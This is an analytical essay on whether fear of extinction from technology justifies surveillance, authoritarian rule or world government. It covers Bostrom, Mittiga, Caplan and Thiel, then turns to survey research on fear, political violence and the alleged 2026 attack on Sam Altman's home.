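*Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) reads Jonas literally, as an advocate of a government that controls every aspect of life, and finds his ethics incompatible with liberal democracy. Dinneen thinks this misses the point. He reads Jonas's talk of tyranny as an exercise in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas described a grim political future so that people would willingly change their habits while they still could.

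Dinneen's reading fits the method well, but it doesn't clear Jonas completely. The warning only works if tyranny would be the last resort, so Jonas still has to believe that a tyrant could do what voters couldn't. His proviso also assumes away most of the difficulty, because he doesn't explain how anyone would get a well-informed tyrant rather than a typical one. And a government that lies about one danger, even for good reasons, will find it harder to convince people about the next one.

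### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because physics students would keep rediscovering the method. Governments might try to confiscate all the glass. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and perhaps execute anyone who has the forbidden materials.

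The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
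- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were certain to survive. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

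Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. Threats of punishment wouldn't stop them. He estimates that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because one person could cause a catastrophe with a destructive enough technology. The remaining option is to catch them before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an official, who could send the police or a drone. He puts the cost at $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

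On this argument, preventing catastrophe would require global governance strong enough to make every state monitor its citizens. If one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hound people with unusual lives, and make everyone blander and more guarded. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad ideology captured it, no rival country would be left to show that something else works better. Even a surveillance system that stayed switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because it would be ready for anyone who wanted to use it. He suggests that several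 independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could look at the data, but he doesn't promise that this would work. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

An elected world federation could run both systems, so the paper is not an argument for dictatorship. But Bostrom concedes that, under the hypothesis, one superpower that imposed its will on everyone else would work just as well. The hypothesis requires only the power to stop what almost everybody opposes, but the tag would record everything, including meetings of the political opposition.

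His argument about timing is harder to answer. A surveillance system takes years to build, while someone could post instructions for a weapon online within days of a scientific discovery. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse one begun in panic. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in haste, which supports his point. Less encouragingly, most of the Act's temporary powers later became permanent.

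### Mittiga on safety and the right to rule

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) describes two levels of legitimacy, or a government's right to rule. *Foundational legitimacy* is a government's ability to keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. That includes access to food, water and shelter, and protection from avoidable catastrophes. *Contingent legitimacy* comes from using power in ways that people find acceptable. Today most people expect elections and individual rights, while in other periods they cared more about a ruler's ancestry or religion.

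In normal times a government can both keep people safe and respect their democratic rights. When it can't do both, Mittiga argues, safety comes first, because people can't enjoy rights or hold elections in a society that has collapsed. Climate change may create that conflict, and he points to Washington State, where voters rejected a carbon fee in 2018. If democratic methods were blocking urgent action, he thinks a government might legitimately restrict meat, censor climate denial, bar candidates with ties to polluting industries, or let some institution overturn a referendum.

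He suggests limiting the measures to those that are necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis demands. He says the Chilean government's crackdown on protesters in 2019 fails this test because peaceful solutions were available and the government was itself the main source of danger. He also insists that he is issuing a warning, and that the way to avoid legitimate authoritarianism is to deal with climate change before authoritarianism becomes necessary. He does not think China's climate policy alone makes its government legitimate.

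The argument depends almost entirely on the word "necessary", and someone has to decide when it applies. Mittiga raises the question of who decides and discusses Schmitt's answer, but mostly replies that nearly every state already has emergency rules. Those rules suit temporary dangers, and he expects the climate crisis to last for decades.

His examples also differ in whether voters can correct a mistake. Voters can throw out a government that rations meat if the policy turns out to be useless, but they lose that power if the government disqualifies candidates and overturns referendums. A defender of emergency climate policy could accept the first kind of measure and refuse the second.

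ZNetwork's *Eco-Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* uses Mittiga's terms but reaches the opposite conclusion, that Western states have failed on climate because they aren't democratic enough. The Washington vote gives some support to both sides. The oil industry spent about $30 million opposing the proposal, which suggests that money distorted the debate. But the proposal lost by 13 points in a direct popular vote, so it's hard to blame the result on a lack of voting.

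### Are the people too ignorant to decide?

Robert Dahl considered guardianship the most serious rival to democracy, and answered it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that guardians would need to know which ends are right, care about those ends more than their own advantage, and have the technical knowledge to achieve them. Very few people have all three. Technical training doesn't supply the first two, and specialists often know little outside their own field. An engineer's calculation of how likely a missile is to hit a city can't settle how many lives to risk for an ally's freedom.

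Supporters of guardianship often compare the state to a hospital, where patients sensibly trust the doctor. Dahl replied that a patient can refuse the treatment or find another doctor. He accepted giving experts a great deal of authority, as long as citizens could take it back. To improve public judgement, he also proposed that about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, study an issue for up to a year with expert help and then announce what they preferred.

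Preventing extinction raises a moral question as well as a technical one, even though nearly everyone opposes extinction. People still have to decide how much freedom to give up for a somewhat smaller chance of it, and virology and climate science can't settle that.

Dahl mostly argues that the guardians would not be good enough. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that the many are likely to decide better than the few. She builds on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a group of varied problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, whereas in a varied group someone else can usually see a next step. Since nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking the next problem will need, Landemore concludes that including everyone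 is safest. Cremer and Kemp rely on this argument when they call for ordinary citizens to have a say in decisions about extinction.

For numerical estimates, simple algebra explains why variety helps. The squared error of a group's average guess equals its members' average squared error minus the spread (the variance) of their guesses. Suppose that 6 of a country's 100 laboratories would fail a safety inspection. Three citizens guess 1, 5 and 9, while three experts all guess 9. The experts' average squared error is 9, lower than the citizens' figure of about 11.7. But the citizens' average guess of 5 is off by one, while the experts' average is off by three.

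This only works if people make different mistakes. If all three citizens had read the same newspaper and guessed 1, their average would have been worse than the experts'. Majority voting has a similar weakness. If 1,001 people vote independently, the majority will be right about 74% of the time when each person has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 26% of the time when each has a 49% chance. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has also criticized Hong and Page's theorem as trivial and argued that their simulation shows the value of randomness rather than diversity.

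An unprecedented danger is a hard case for Landemore, because nobody, including experts, has had a chance to learn from past mistakes. It is also a hard case for guardians. Cremer and Kemp complain that people who study existential risk are unusually alike in class, nationality and outlook, and that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field. The members of a panel chosen from this field might share blind spots.

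The best evidence against voters is about the spending they reward rather than what they know. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has little reason to prevent a catastrophe that voters have never seen. This weakness would probably be worse for a danger that might not arrive for fifty years, but the study doesn't show that dictators spend more on prevention.

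### Would a stronger government do better?

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain on the strength of those reports, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. The government had enough power to move food but lacked honest information, in large part because it was so powerful. As Cremer and Kemp admit, democracies have been less successful against ordinary malnutrition, which gets less news coverage.

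Strong governments can also create the danger. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the truth did not come out officially until 1992. Democracies have created such dangers too. The United States built the first atomic bombs and remains the only country to have used them in war. But those in charge of a worldwide surveillance system would probably include the armies, companies and powerful states that Cremer and Kemp see as the main makers of catastrophic technology, and the system would watch everyone except them.

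Several democracies, including Britain, Switzerland and New Zealand, publish national risk assessments that cover at least some global catastrophes. New Zealand's was secret at first and drew harsh criticism once it became public, which gave officials a chance to fix it. An autocracy may have a better secret plan, but outsiders can't check it. A country can publish a plan and still be unprepared. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then lost very many people to Covid-19. Still, governments that broke democratic standards during the pandemic had no detectable advantage in reported deaths.

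Research doesn't support a simple ranking of democracies and autocracies on climate action. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* shows that autocracies vary a good deal in their climate efforts, depending on both their fossil fuel wealth and the constraints on their rulers. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that businesses that profit from carbon can capture the policy process in either kind of regime. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) notes that there is little research on authoritarian countries, even though their share of emissions is growing. Replacing a democracy with an autocracy to protect the climate would therefore be a gamble, because the result would depend on the kind of autocracy that took over.

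Cremer and Kemp call governments' tendency to reach for emergency powers the "stomp reflex". Officials often justify these powers on the grounds that the public will panic. Disaster researchers have found that mass panic is mostly a myth, and that those who do panic tend to be the people in charge, who fear disorder and losing control. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, exaggerated reports of violence spread, and the mayor ordered police to switch from search and rescue to going after looters while people were still trapped in their houses.

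The same two critics want their field to consider outright bans, and they give weather modification as an example. During the Vietnam War, the American military seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes. A 1976 treaty then banned hostile uses of weather modification, and it seems to have curtailed research into it without a world government or freedom tags. The case is encouraging, but weather weapons were easy to give up because they had never been very useful, and states gave up much less when the technology was the atomic bomb.

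Cremer and Kemp are less fair when they call mass surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution". He presented them as what the hypothesis would require if it were true, and declined to say whether they would be worthwhile overall. But their worry still holds, because a minister who wanted such a system could quote the box of policy implications at the top of his paper and leave out the rest. The box says that protection against some inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

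### How much tyranny is survival worth?

Suppose that a new security agency would cut the chance of human extinction this century from 2.0% to 1.5%, but would also add some chance of a permanent tyranny. These numbers are invented. To compare the two, count the badness of extinction as 1 and the badness of permanent tyranny as some fraction of that. The agency is worth having if

cut in extinction risk > added chance of tyranny × badness of tyranny.

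If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1 percentage point. If it is a tenth as bad, the break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 points. So if the agency would add a 2-point chance of tyranny, two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether to create the agency, because they disagree about how bad tyranny is.

They are unlikely to agree on the facts. The next table keeps the added chance of tyranny at 2 points and changes only how well the agency works.

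| Extinction risk falls from 2.0% to | Break-even if tyranny is half as bad | Verdict | Break-even if tyranny is a tenth as bad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 points | Accept | 15 points | Accept |
| 1.5% | 1 point | Reject | 5 points | Accept |
| 1.9% | 0.2 points | Reject | 1 point | Reject |

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction to within half a percentage point. Published estimates of catastrophe this century, such as Ord's one in six and Rees's one in two, differ by far more than the imaginary agency's entire effect. The agency might also backfire, perhaps by provoking a war with a country that refused inspections. If there were a one-in-five chance that it would raise the extinction risk by 1 point instead of lowering it, the average cut would drop from 0.5 points to 0.2. Even someone who thinks tyranny is only a tenth as bad as extinction would then judge the agency's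 expected benefit and harm to be equal.

The uncertainty doesn't always favour caution about new powers. If a frightened government would otherwise build something worse in the middle of a crisis, the agency might lower the chance of tyranny as well as the chance of catastrophe. This is Bostrom's point about acting in calm times. The calculation can't show whether the agency would make tyranny more or less likely. It is useful mainly because people who use it have to state how much protection they expect, how dangerous they think the remedy is, and how bad they think tyranny would be.

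The first premise, that extinction would be an immense loss, matters less here than one would expect. A permanent tyranny would also harm every future generation, so if the future is a thousand times larger, both losses grow a thousandfold and the break-even point stays the same.

A temporary tyranny is easier to justify by this reasoning. If humanity could otherwise expect 10,000 more years, and a year under tyranny is as bad as a year that never happens, then a forty-year dictatorship is 0.4% as bad as extinction. The half-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would justify the dictatorship even if it were certain to happen. With a longer future, the same reasoning would justify almost any crime that eventually ended.

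Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's claim, from an earlier paper, that even the tiniest cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. They compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, it outweighs the loss of the wallet. As one remedy, they suggest leaving out of the calculation any danger that falls below a threshold of plausibility. That would rule out the mugger's offer, but people would then argue about where to set the threshold.

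### Caplan's fear of a world without an outside

In the chapter that gives his 5% estimate for a lasting world tyranny, Bryan Caplan explains why he considers world government the main danger, more worrying than the disasters it is meant to prevent. Past totalitarian regimes softened when a leader died and less committed successors took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. They also lost confidence because their citizens and officials could see that people in freer countries lived better. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with, and better surveillance could help the government choose loyal successors.

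Caplan puts the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that world government would raise that chance by about 25 percentage points. By the break-even rule, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 12.5 points if tyranny is half as bad as extinction, or 2.5 points if it is a tenth as bad. The half-point cut in the example is far too small. But someone who accepted Ord's estimate of one in six, and thought a world government could remove most of that risk, could use Caplan's numbers to argue for one.

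All these numbers are guesses, because there has never been a world government and no totalitarian state has lasted a century. North Korea, where one family has ruled for three generations, suggests that succession isn't always the weak point he describes.

In the passage that Econlib reproduces, he concludes that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing in particular about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while several that waged total war on it starved. That is a good reason to distrust grand programmes, but the lesson is a poor guide to dangers that worsen with delay or allow no second attempt. Inaction would have been a mistake when governments learned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. They agreed by treaty in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and no country lost its independence as a result.

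### Thiel and the politics of Armageddon

Peter Thiel's version also describes how the world state would come to power. In the Hoover Institution interview, he starts from two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic figure takes over the world. Neither author convincingly explains why everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing reason, because people who are scared enough of Armageddon will accept a world state. No other country could check such a state or take in people fleeing it. To stop dangerous research, it might have to monitor every keystroke.

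Thiel also thinks people should fear both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but should worry far more about the Antichrist because nobody does. In his view, respectable newspapers discuss Armageddon, whereas anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds mad.

Caplan also makes Thiel's point about a world state with nothing outside it, and it is close to Bostrom's idea of a single point of failure. Thiel's claim that the danger is neglected is weaker. A danger isn't likely just because few people discuss it, and many voters and politicians object to world government without referring to the Antichrist.

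His mechanism has also been tested for decades. People have heard warnings of nuclear Armageddon since 1945, yet the United Nations has grown from 51 member states to 193, and none has given up its sovereignty to a world government. Frightened states have mostly held on to their sovereignty and strengthened their armies, and several have built nuclear weapons. A worse scare could have a different effect.

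Most proposals to control dangerous technology call for treaties rather than a world government. A treaty covers a particular subject and binds the states that join. Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit factories in member countries, but those countries still run their own elections, courts and police. Thiel accepts the distinction between treaties and world government for trade. He told the Hoover Institution that countries should perhaps have trade treaties if sceptics negotiate them.

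But a treaty that any state can leave won't reliably stop a determined one, as North Korea showed, and the vulnerable world hypothesis requires reliable prevention. Thiel's opponents who defend a treaty because it leaves countries free should admit that it also leaves some of the danger in place. Removing the danger entirely would require something closer to what Thiel fears.

Thiel draws other lines that are harder to defend. According to Reason, his 2025 lectures counted "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an Antichrist-like system, and he remarked that it had become quite difficult to hide one's money. As a rich man, Thiel has an obvious interest in portraying rules that stop rich people from hiding money as signs of the Antichrist, though such rules may be intrusive and libertarians have long objected to them.

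The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* adds that Thiel has named technology regulation as a possible Antichrist, while Palantir, the company he co-founded, helps the American government with surveillance. These facts are a reason to ask what a particular regulation does, who can repeal it, and who would profit if it were repealed. They don't refute what he says about world government, since people with bad motives can be right.

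Thiel objects to slowing technology down. He told the Hoover Institution that a society without growth would turn nasty and drift towards totalitarianism, because people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth. That may be true if all progress halted, but it is much less plausible for a ban on one kind of weapon or experiment. The weather treaty, for example, did no visible harm to growth.

Fear of tyranny can lead people to excuse abuses, just as fear of extinction can. Reason reports that Thiel spoke fondly of an older anti-communism that allowed "some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse, and praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s for operating as a kind of rogue agency. The historian Robert Fuller, who has written a book on America's habit of naming Antichrists, told The New Republic that once people describe their opponents as cosmic evil, they no longer compromise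 with them. A voter who believes that a climate treaty is the first step to the reign of Satan is unlikely to negotiate over its terms.

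## From fear of extinction to political violence

People who see their opponents as servants of evil may stop bargaining with them, and a few may decide to attack them. Belief in imminent extinction could lead someone to violence by a fairly simple route. The person comes to think that a technology will kill everyone, so almost any other harm seems small by comparison. Extinction seems only a few years away, too soon for elections or treaties to prevent it. A handful of people seem responsible, and their names are public. Petitions and protests seem to achieve nothing. Finally, friends or strangers online approve of violence, or at least don't object to it.

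### Which steps the research supports

By itself, expecting the end of the world is a very poor predictor of violence. Nearly a third of the Americans whom Billet and colleagues surveyed expected it within their lifetime. Jehovah's Witnesses have preached for generations that Armageddon is near, and they refuse military service. Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, prophesied a final war, and in March 1995 his followers released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The prophecy helped members justify killing, but much else pushed them towards it. Aum was a closed group that punished dissent, had already murdered critics and expected a police raid.

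There is better evidence that having someone to blame matters. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes a survey in which Americans named the one person they thought was doing the most harm to the country. Many then supported aggression, or even violence, against that person. A culprit may matter because it gives frightened people someone to be angry with. *How Emotional Traits and Practices Lead to Support* (Anastasio, Perliger and Shortland, 2023) linked aspects of both anger and anxiety to support for political violence in a survey of 1,202 people. Godefroidt's review of terrorism research, however, tied support for military retaliation to anger rather than fear.

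In *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal CTC Sentinel, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that AI makes blame harder to assign. An algorithm may refuse someone's benefits claim because of choices made months earlier by designers who did not know the person existed. He calls this an "accountability gap" and expects angry people to blame whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local politician who approved a data centre. He acknowledges that he has not tested this theory. It also fits fear of extinction less well than it fits a refused claim, because the heads of the leading AI companies are famous and openly say what they are trying to build.

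The step with the most evidence behind it is the feeling that politics is closed. In four European countries, people who felt that society excluded their group were more likely to support political violence, though their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken the link (Hedrih, 2026, *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*). PsyPost describes research in which anger was associated with support for undemocratic and violent behaviour among people who thought officials didn't care about their opinions. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, followed the same Americans from one year to the next and found that those who said "I gave up on politics" were more likely to have become more supportive of violence (UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, *Political Violence*).

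None of this research was about extinction, but it suggests why expecting it by a certain date could be dangerous. An election three years away is no use to someone who expects everyone to be dead in two, so political channels can seem closed to that person even when they are open.

The evidence on groups is more mixed. The Davis researchers found that people who used social media were more likely to support violence. But Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports that the 16% of Americans who think political violence is sometimes acceptable tend to feel socially isolated, so some people may support violence because they have no friends to talk them out of it. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone, and found that in almost two-thirds of cases the attacker had told family or friends beforehand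 what they intended to do, so other people often had a chance to intervene.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that in the early hours of 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the federal complaint, which CTC Sentinel summarises, he then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Investigators say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction", along with the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. They also found online writings warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

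Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). On 8 July the court heard that his diagnosis would allow him to seek diversion, meaning treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence was not pursuing this. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

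Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. Such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

If the allegations are true, the case matches much of the proposed route, including the enormous stakes and the named culprits. It would still be hard to say what part the fear of extinction played. Someone in a psychotic state may fixate on whatever danger is in the news, and in another decade might have attacked a different target for a different reason. Or the belief may have provided a target and a justification that the illness alone would not have. Both could be true, and a verdict on his guilt might not settle what part the fear played. About a third of the attackers in Gill,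 Horgan and Deckert's study had a history of mental illness, so illness and ideology can occur together.

### Extinction, jobs and data centres

Four days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Veilleux-Lepage treats the two incidents as possible signs of a pattern in which people attack whoever they hold responsible for AI. But the note didn't mention extinction, and people have other reasons to oppose a data centre, such as electricity prices.

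Those other reasons are widespread. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, 41% were worried that they would lose work to AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* describes a populist backlash in which people see AI as a project that an out-of-touch elite is forcing on them. It cites a Gallup poll in which the share of young people who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%.

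Veilleux-Lepage sorts the grievances into three areas:

- **Economic order:** lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and environmental costs for places that never agreed to bear them.
- **State and institutional power:** weak regulation, surveillance, the military use of AI, and danger to civilisation itself.
- **Social and personal life:** the loss of community and identity, and direct harm to individuals.

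Fear of extinction is therefore only one part of one area. He thinks the grievances reinforce one another in practice, and one person can hold several. But they call for different remedies. A treaty on dangerous AI could reassure someone who expects everyone to die, but it wouldn't compensate people for lost jobs or lower their electricity bills.

Violence against technology is also much older than the fear of AI. *Anti-technology extremism* is political extremism that treats technology or the whole industrial system as an enemy to destroy. Its best-known figure is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose mail bombs killed three Americans between 1978 and 1995. He argued that the industrial system had escaped human control and that people were unsuited to life in it. The political scientist Mauro Lubrano has traced similar ideas among violent anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.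 He argues that opposition to technology could become a major driver of political violence (Lubrano, 2025).

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes people whose only aim is to destroy technology from movements that adopt the idea for other purposes. The German Volcano Group, for instance, sabotaged a Tesla factory because it considered Elon Musk a "techno-fascist", according to Tech Policy Press. Some of these people hope industrial civilisation will collapse, which is nearly the opposite of what people who fear extinction want, even if both hate the same company.

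### What surveys can and can't predict

According to GNET, a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Statisticians call an association robust if it holds when the analysis is changed. Such an association can still be small, and it doesn't show that the fear came first. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction, since it can include worries about jobs or privacy.

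*Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, found that seven other fears and hatreds, including racism, xenophobia and hostile sexism, were also each strongly associated with support for violence. People who dislike technology also tend to be lonely, hostile to the establishment, and pessimistic about democracy and other people, according to DC Journal. Any of these could make someone both afraid of technology and more accepting of violence, even if the fear itself doesn't increase support for violence.

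Americans' attitudes toward political violence have been fairly steady. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* reports a Davis survey of 8,248 adults, in which the share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3% in mid-2024 to 35.6% in mid-2025. Strong personal willingness to commit violence did not change. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both support and willingness had fallen by mid-2026. Young Americans had meanwhile become angrier about AI, so their anger was evidently not enough to raise the national figures. However, national figures could easily miss a change among a few hundred people.

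The 2025 results also show that opinions about violence are only loosely tied to willingness to commit it. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans' views on political violence* reports that 52.2% of Republicans who support Donald Trump's MAGA movement thought violence was justified for at least one aim, compared with 32.1% of strong Democrats. But 1.4% of the MAGA Republicans and 2.0% of the strong Democrats said they were very or completely willing to injure someone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* found a similar pattern among Republicans and Democrats in 2022.

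Even the small figures are probably too high. If 1.5% of American adults were really ready to kill for politics, there would be about four million of them. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) found that vague questions and careless answers inflate such results. Earlier surveys had put support for partisan violence at a median of 18.5%, but it was 2.9% with clearer questions and attentive respondents. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (Ohio State's IDEA, 2025) describes a survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions and also found far less support than ordinary polls do.

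Careless answers can make unrelated views appear correlated. In this invented survey of 1,000 people, 970 answer honestly, and fear of technology makes no difference to their views on violence. The other 30 agree with every question to finish quickly.

| Who supports violence | People who say they fear technology | People who say they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers only | 3 of 300 (1%) | 7 of 670 (1%) |
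| With the 30 careless people | 33 of 330 (10%) | 7 of 670 (1%) |

The inattentive respondents make fearful people look ten times as likely to support violence. Careful researchers screen for inattention, but Westwood and colleagues found that it had made the known correlates of support for violence look about four times as strong as they were.

Even if people who fear technology are more likely to support violence, that correlation would be nearly useless for finding attackers. Suppose that 30 million of a country's 100 million adults fear technology, and that 2% of them support violence, compared with 1% of everyone else. That makes 600,000 supporters of violence among the fearful and 700,000 among the rest. If one supporter in 100,000 attacks someone, six attackers will come from the fearful and seven from the rest. Police who watched everyone who feared technology would be watching five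 million people for each attacker, and would still miss more than half of the attackers.

The people who support political violence differ from those who commit it. Men commit most political violence, but *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalyses three decades of research, finds little evidence that gender predicts support for it. The number of attacks can also change while public opinion stays the same. *Political Violence Overview 2026* (Kleinfeld, 2026) cites figures showing that terrorism and targeted violence in the United States rose by 34.5% in the first eight months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024.

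### What campaigners say about violence

The main groups that campaign against advanced AI reject violence. PauseAI tells its protesters to stay peaceful and obey the law. Stop AI, which has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, describes itself as nonviolent. In November 2025 it announced that a member had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled the member and warned the police. In that case the group worked to prevent violence. The Lowy Institute argues that such campaigns express genuine public concern, and that confusing them with violent extremism harms democratic debate. It adds that even Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the entire technological system, advocates legal and nonviolent means.

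Campaigners also argue that violence would be counterproductive. Several companies in at least two countries are racing to build advanced AI, so the loss of one executive would barely slow the race. An attack would win the industry sympathy and make it easier to dismiss anyone who warns about extinction as a dangerous crank. There is considerable historical evidence for this argument. The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) examined 28 terrorist groups and found they had achieved only 7% of their policy aims. Omar Wasow (2020) found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white American voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent civil rights protests moved them towards the Democrats.

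Intimidation sometimes works on individuals. A neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up research on monkeys in 2006 after animal rights activists harassed his family. But other laboratories carried on, and AI companies have far more money and staff than a university laboratory. The argument that violence doesn't work also can't be the whole case against it, since it implies that an attack would be fine if it worked. Someone who kills to prevent a catastrophe has to be right about the catastrophe, and being certain doesn't guarantee that. Bertrand Russell was certain enough about nuclear war to recommend threatening to start one.

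Eliezer Yudkowsky does want governments to use force to restrict AI. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, he called for an international ban on training very large AI systems and wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics accused him of inciting violence. He replied that he was describing how states should enforce a treaty. He said he opposed violence by individuals, which he thought would not stop AI anyway.

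Enforcing a treaty differs from private violence. Governments can announce the treaty's rules in advance, so that everyone knows how to avoid the penalty. Legislators can debate it, and voters can remove the ministers who enforce it. A man with a petrol bomb is subject to none of these checks. If private citizens could kill whenever they foresaw a disaster, people with opposite fears would soon be killing one another.

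The distinction is weaker for a country that never signed the treaty. Its citizens had no vote on it, and an airstrike on them could start a war, perhaps a nuclear one. Yudkowsky accepted some risk of that, which puts his position fairly close to Russell's in 1948. His distinction also depends on the hope that governments will act, so it may not persuade a reader who accepts his forecast but has lost that hope.

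That possibility leads some researchers to blame the language of the warnings. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism, wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism", and to base what they say on facts instead of fear. This is good advice against exaggeration, but it doesn't help much when someone honestly believes a danger is real and terrifying, because an accurate description would be frightening too. The industry's optimists may also contribute. Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that "AI evangelism", in which businessmen present enormous disruption as inevitable, can make vulnerable people desperate. A speaker who describes the danger and also explains what ordinary citizens can lawfully do about it at least doesn't suggest that they have no political way to respond.

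### The attack or the response?

Violence harms democracy directly when it frightens people out of taking part. If councillors expect gunfire after a vote on a data centre, some will vote differently and others won't stand again, and neither effect depends on government action. The fear spreads well beyond the victims. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) finds that fewer than 1% of Americans endorse partisan murder, but many say less about politics because they are afraid of violence.

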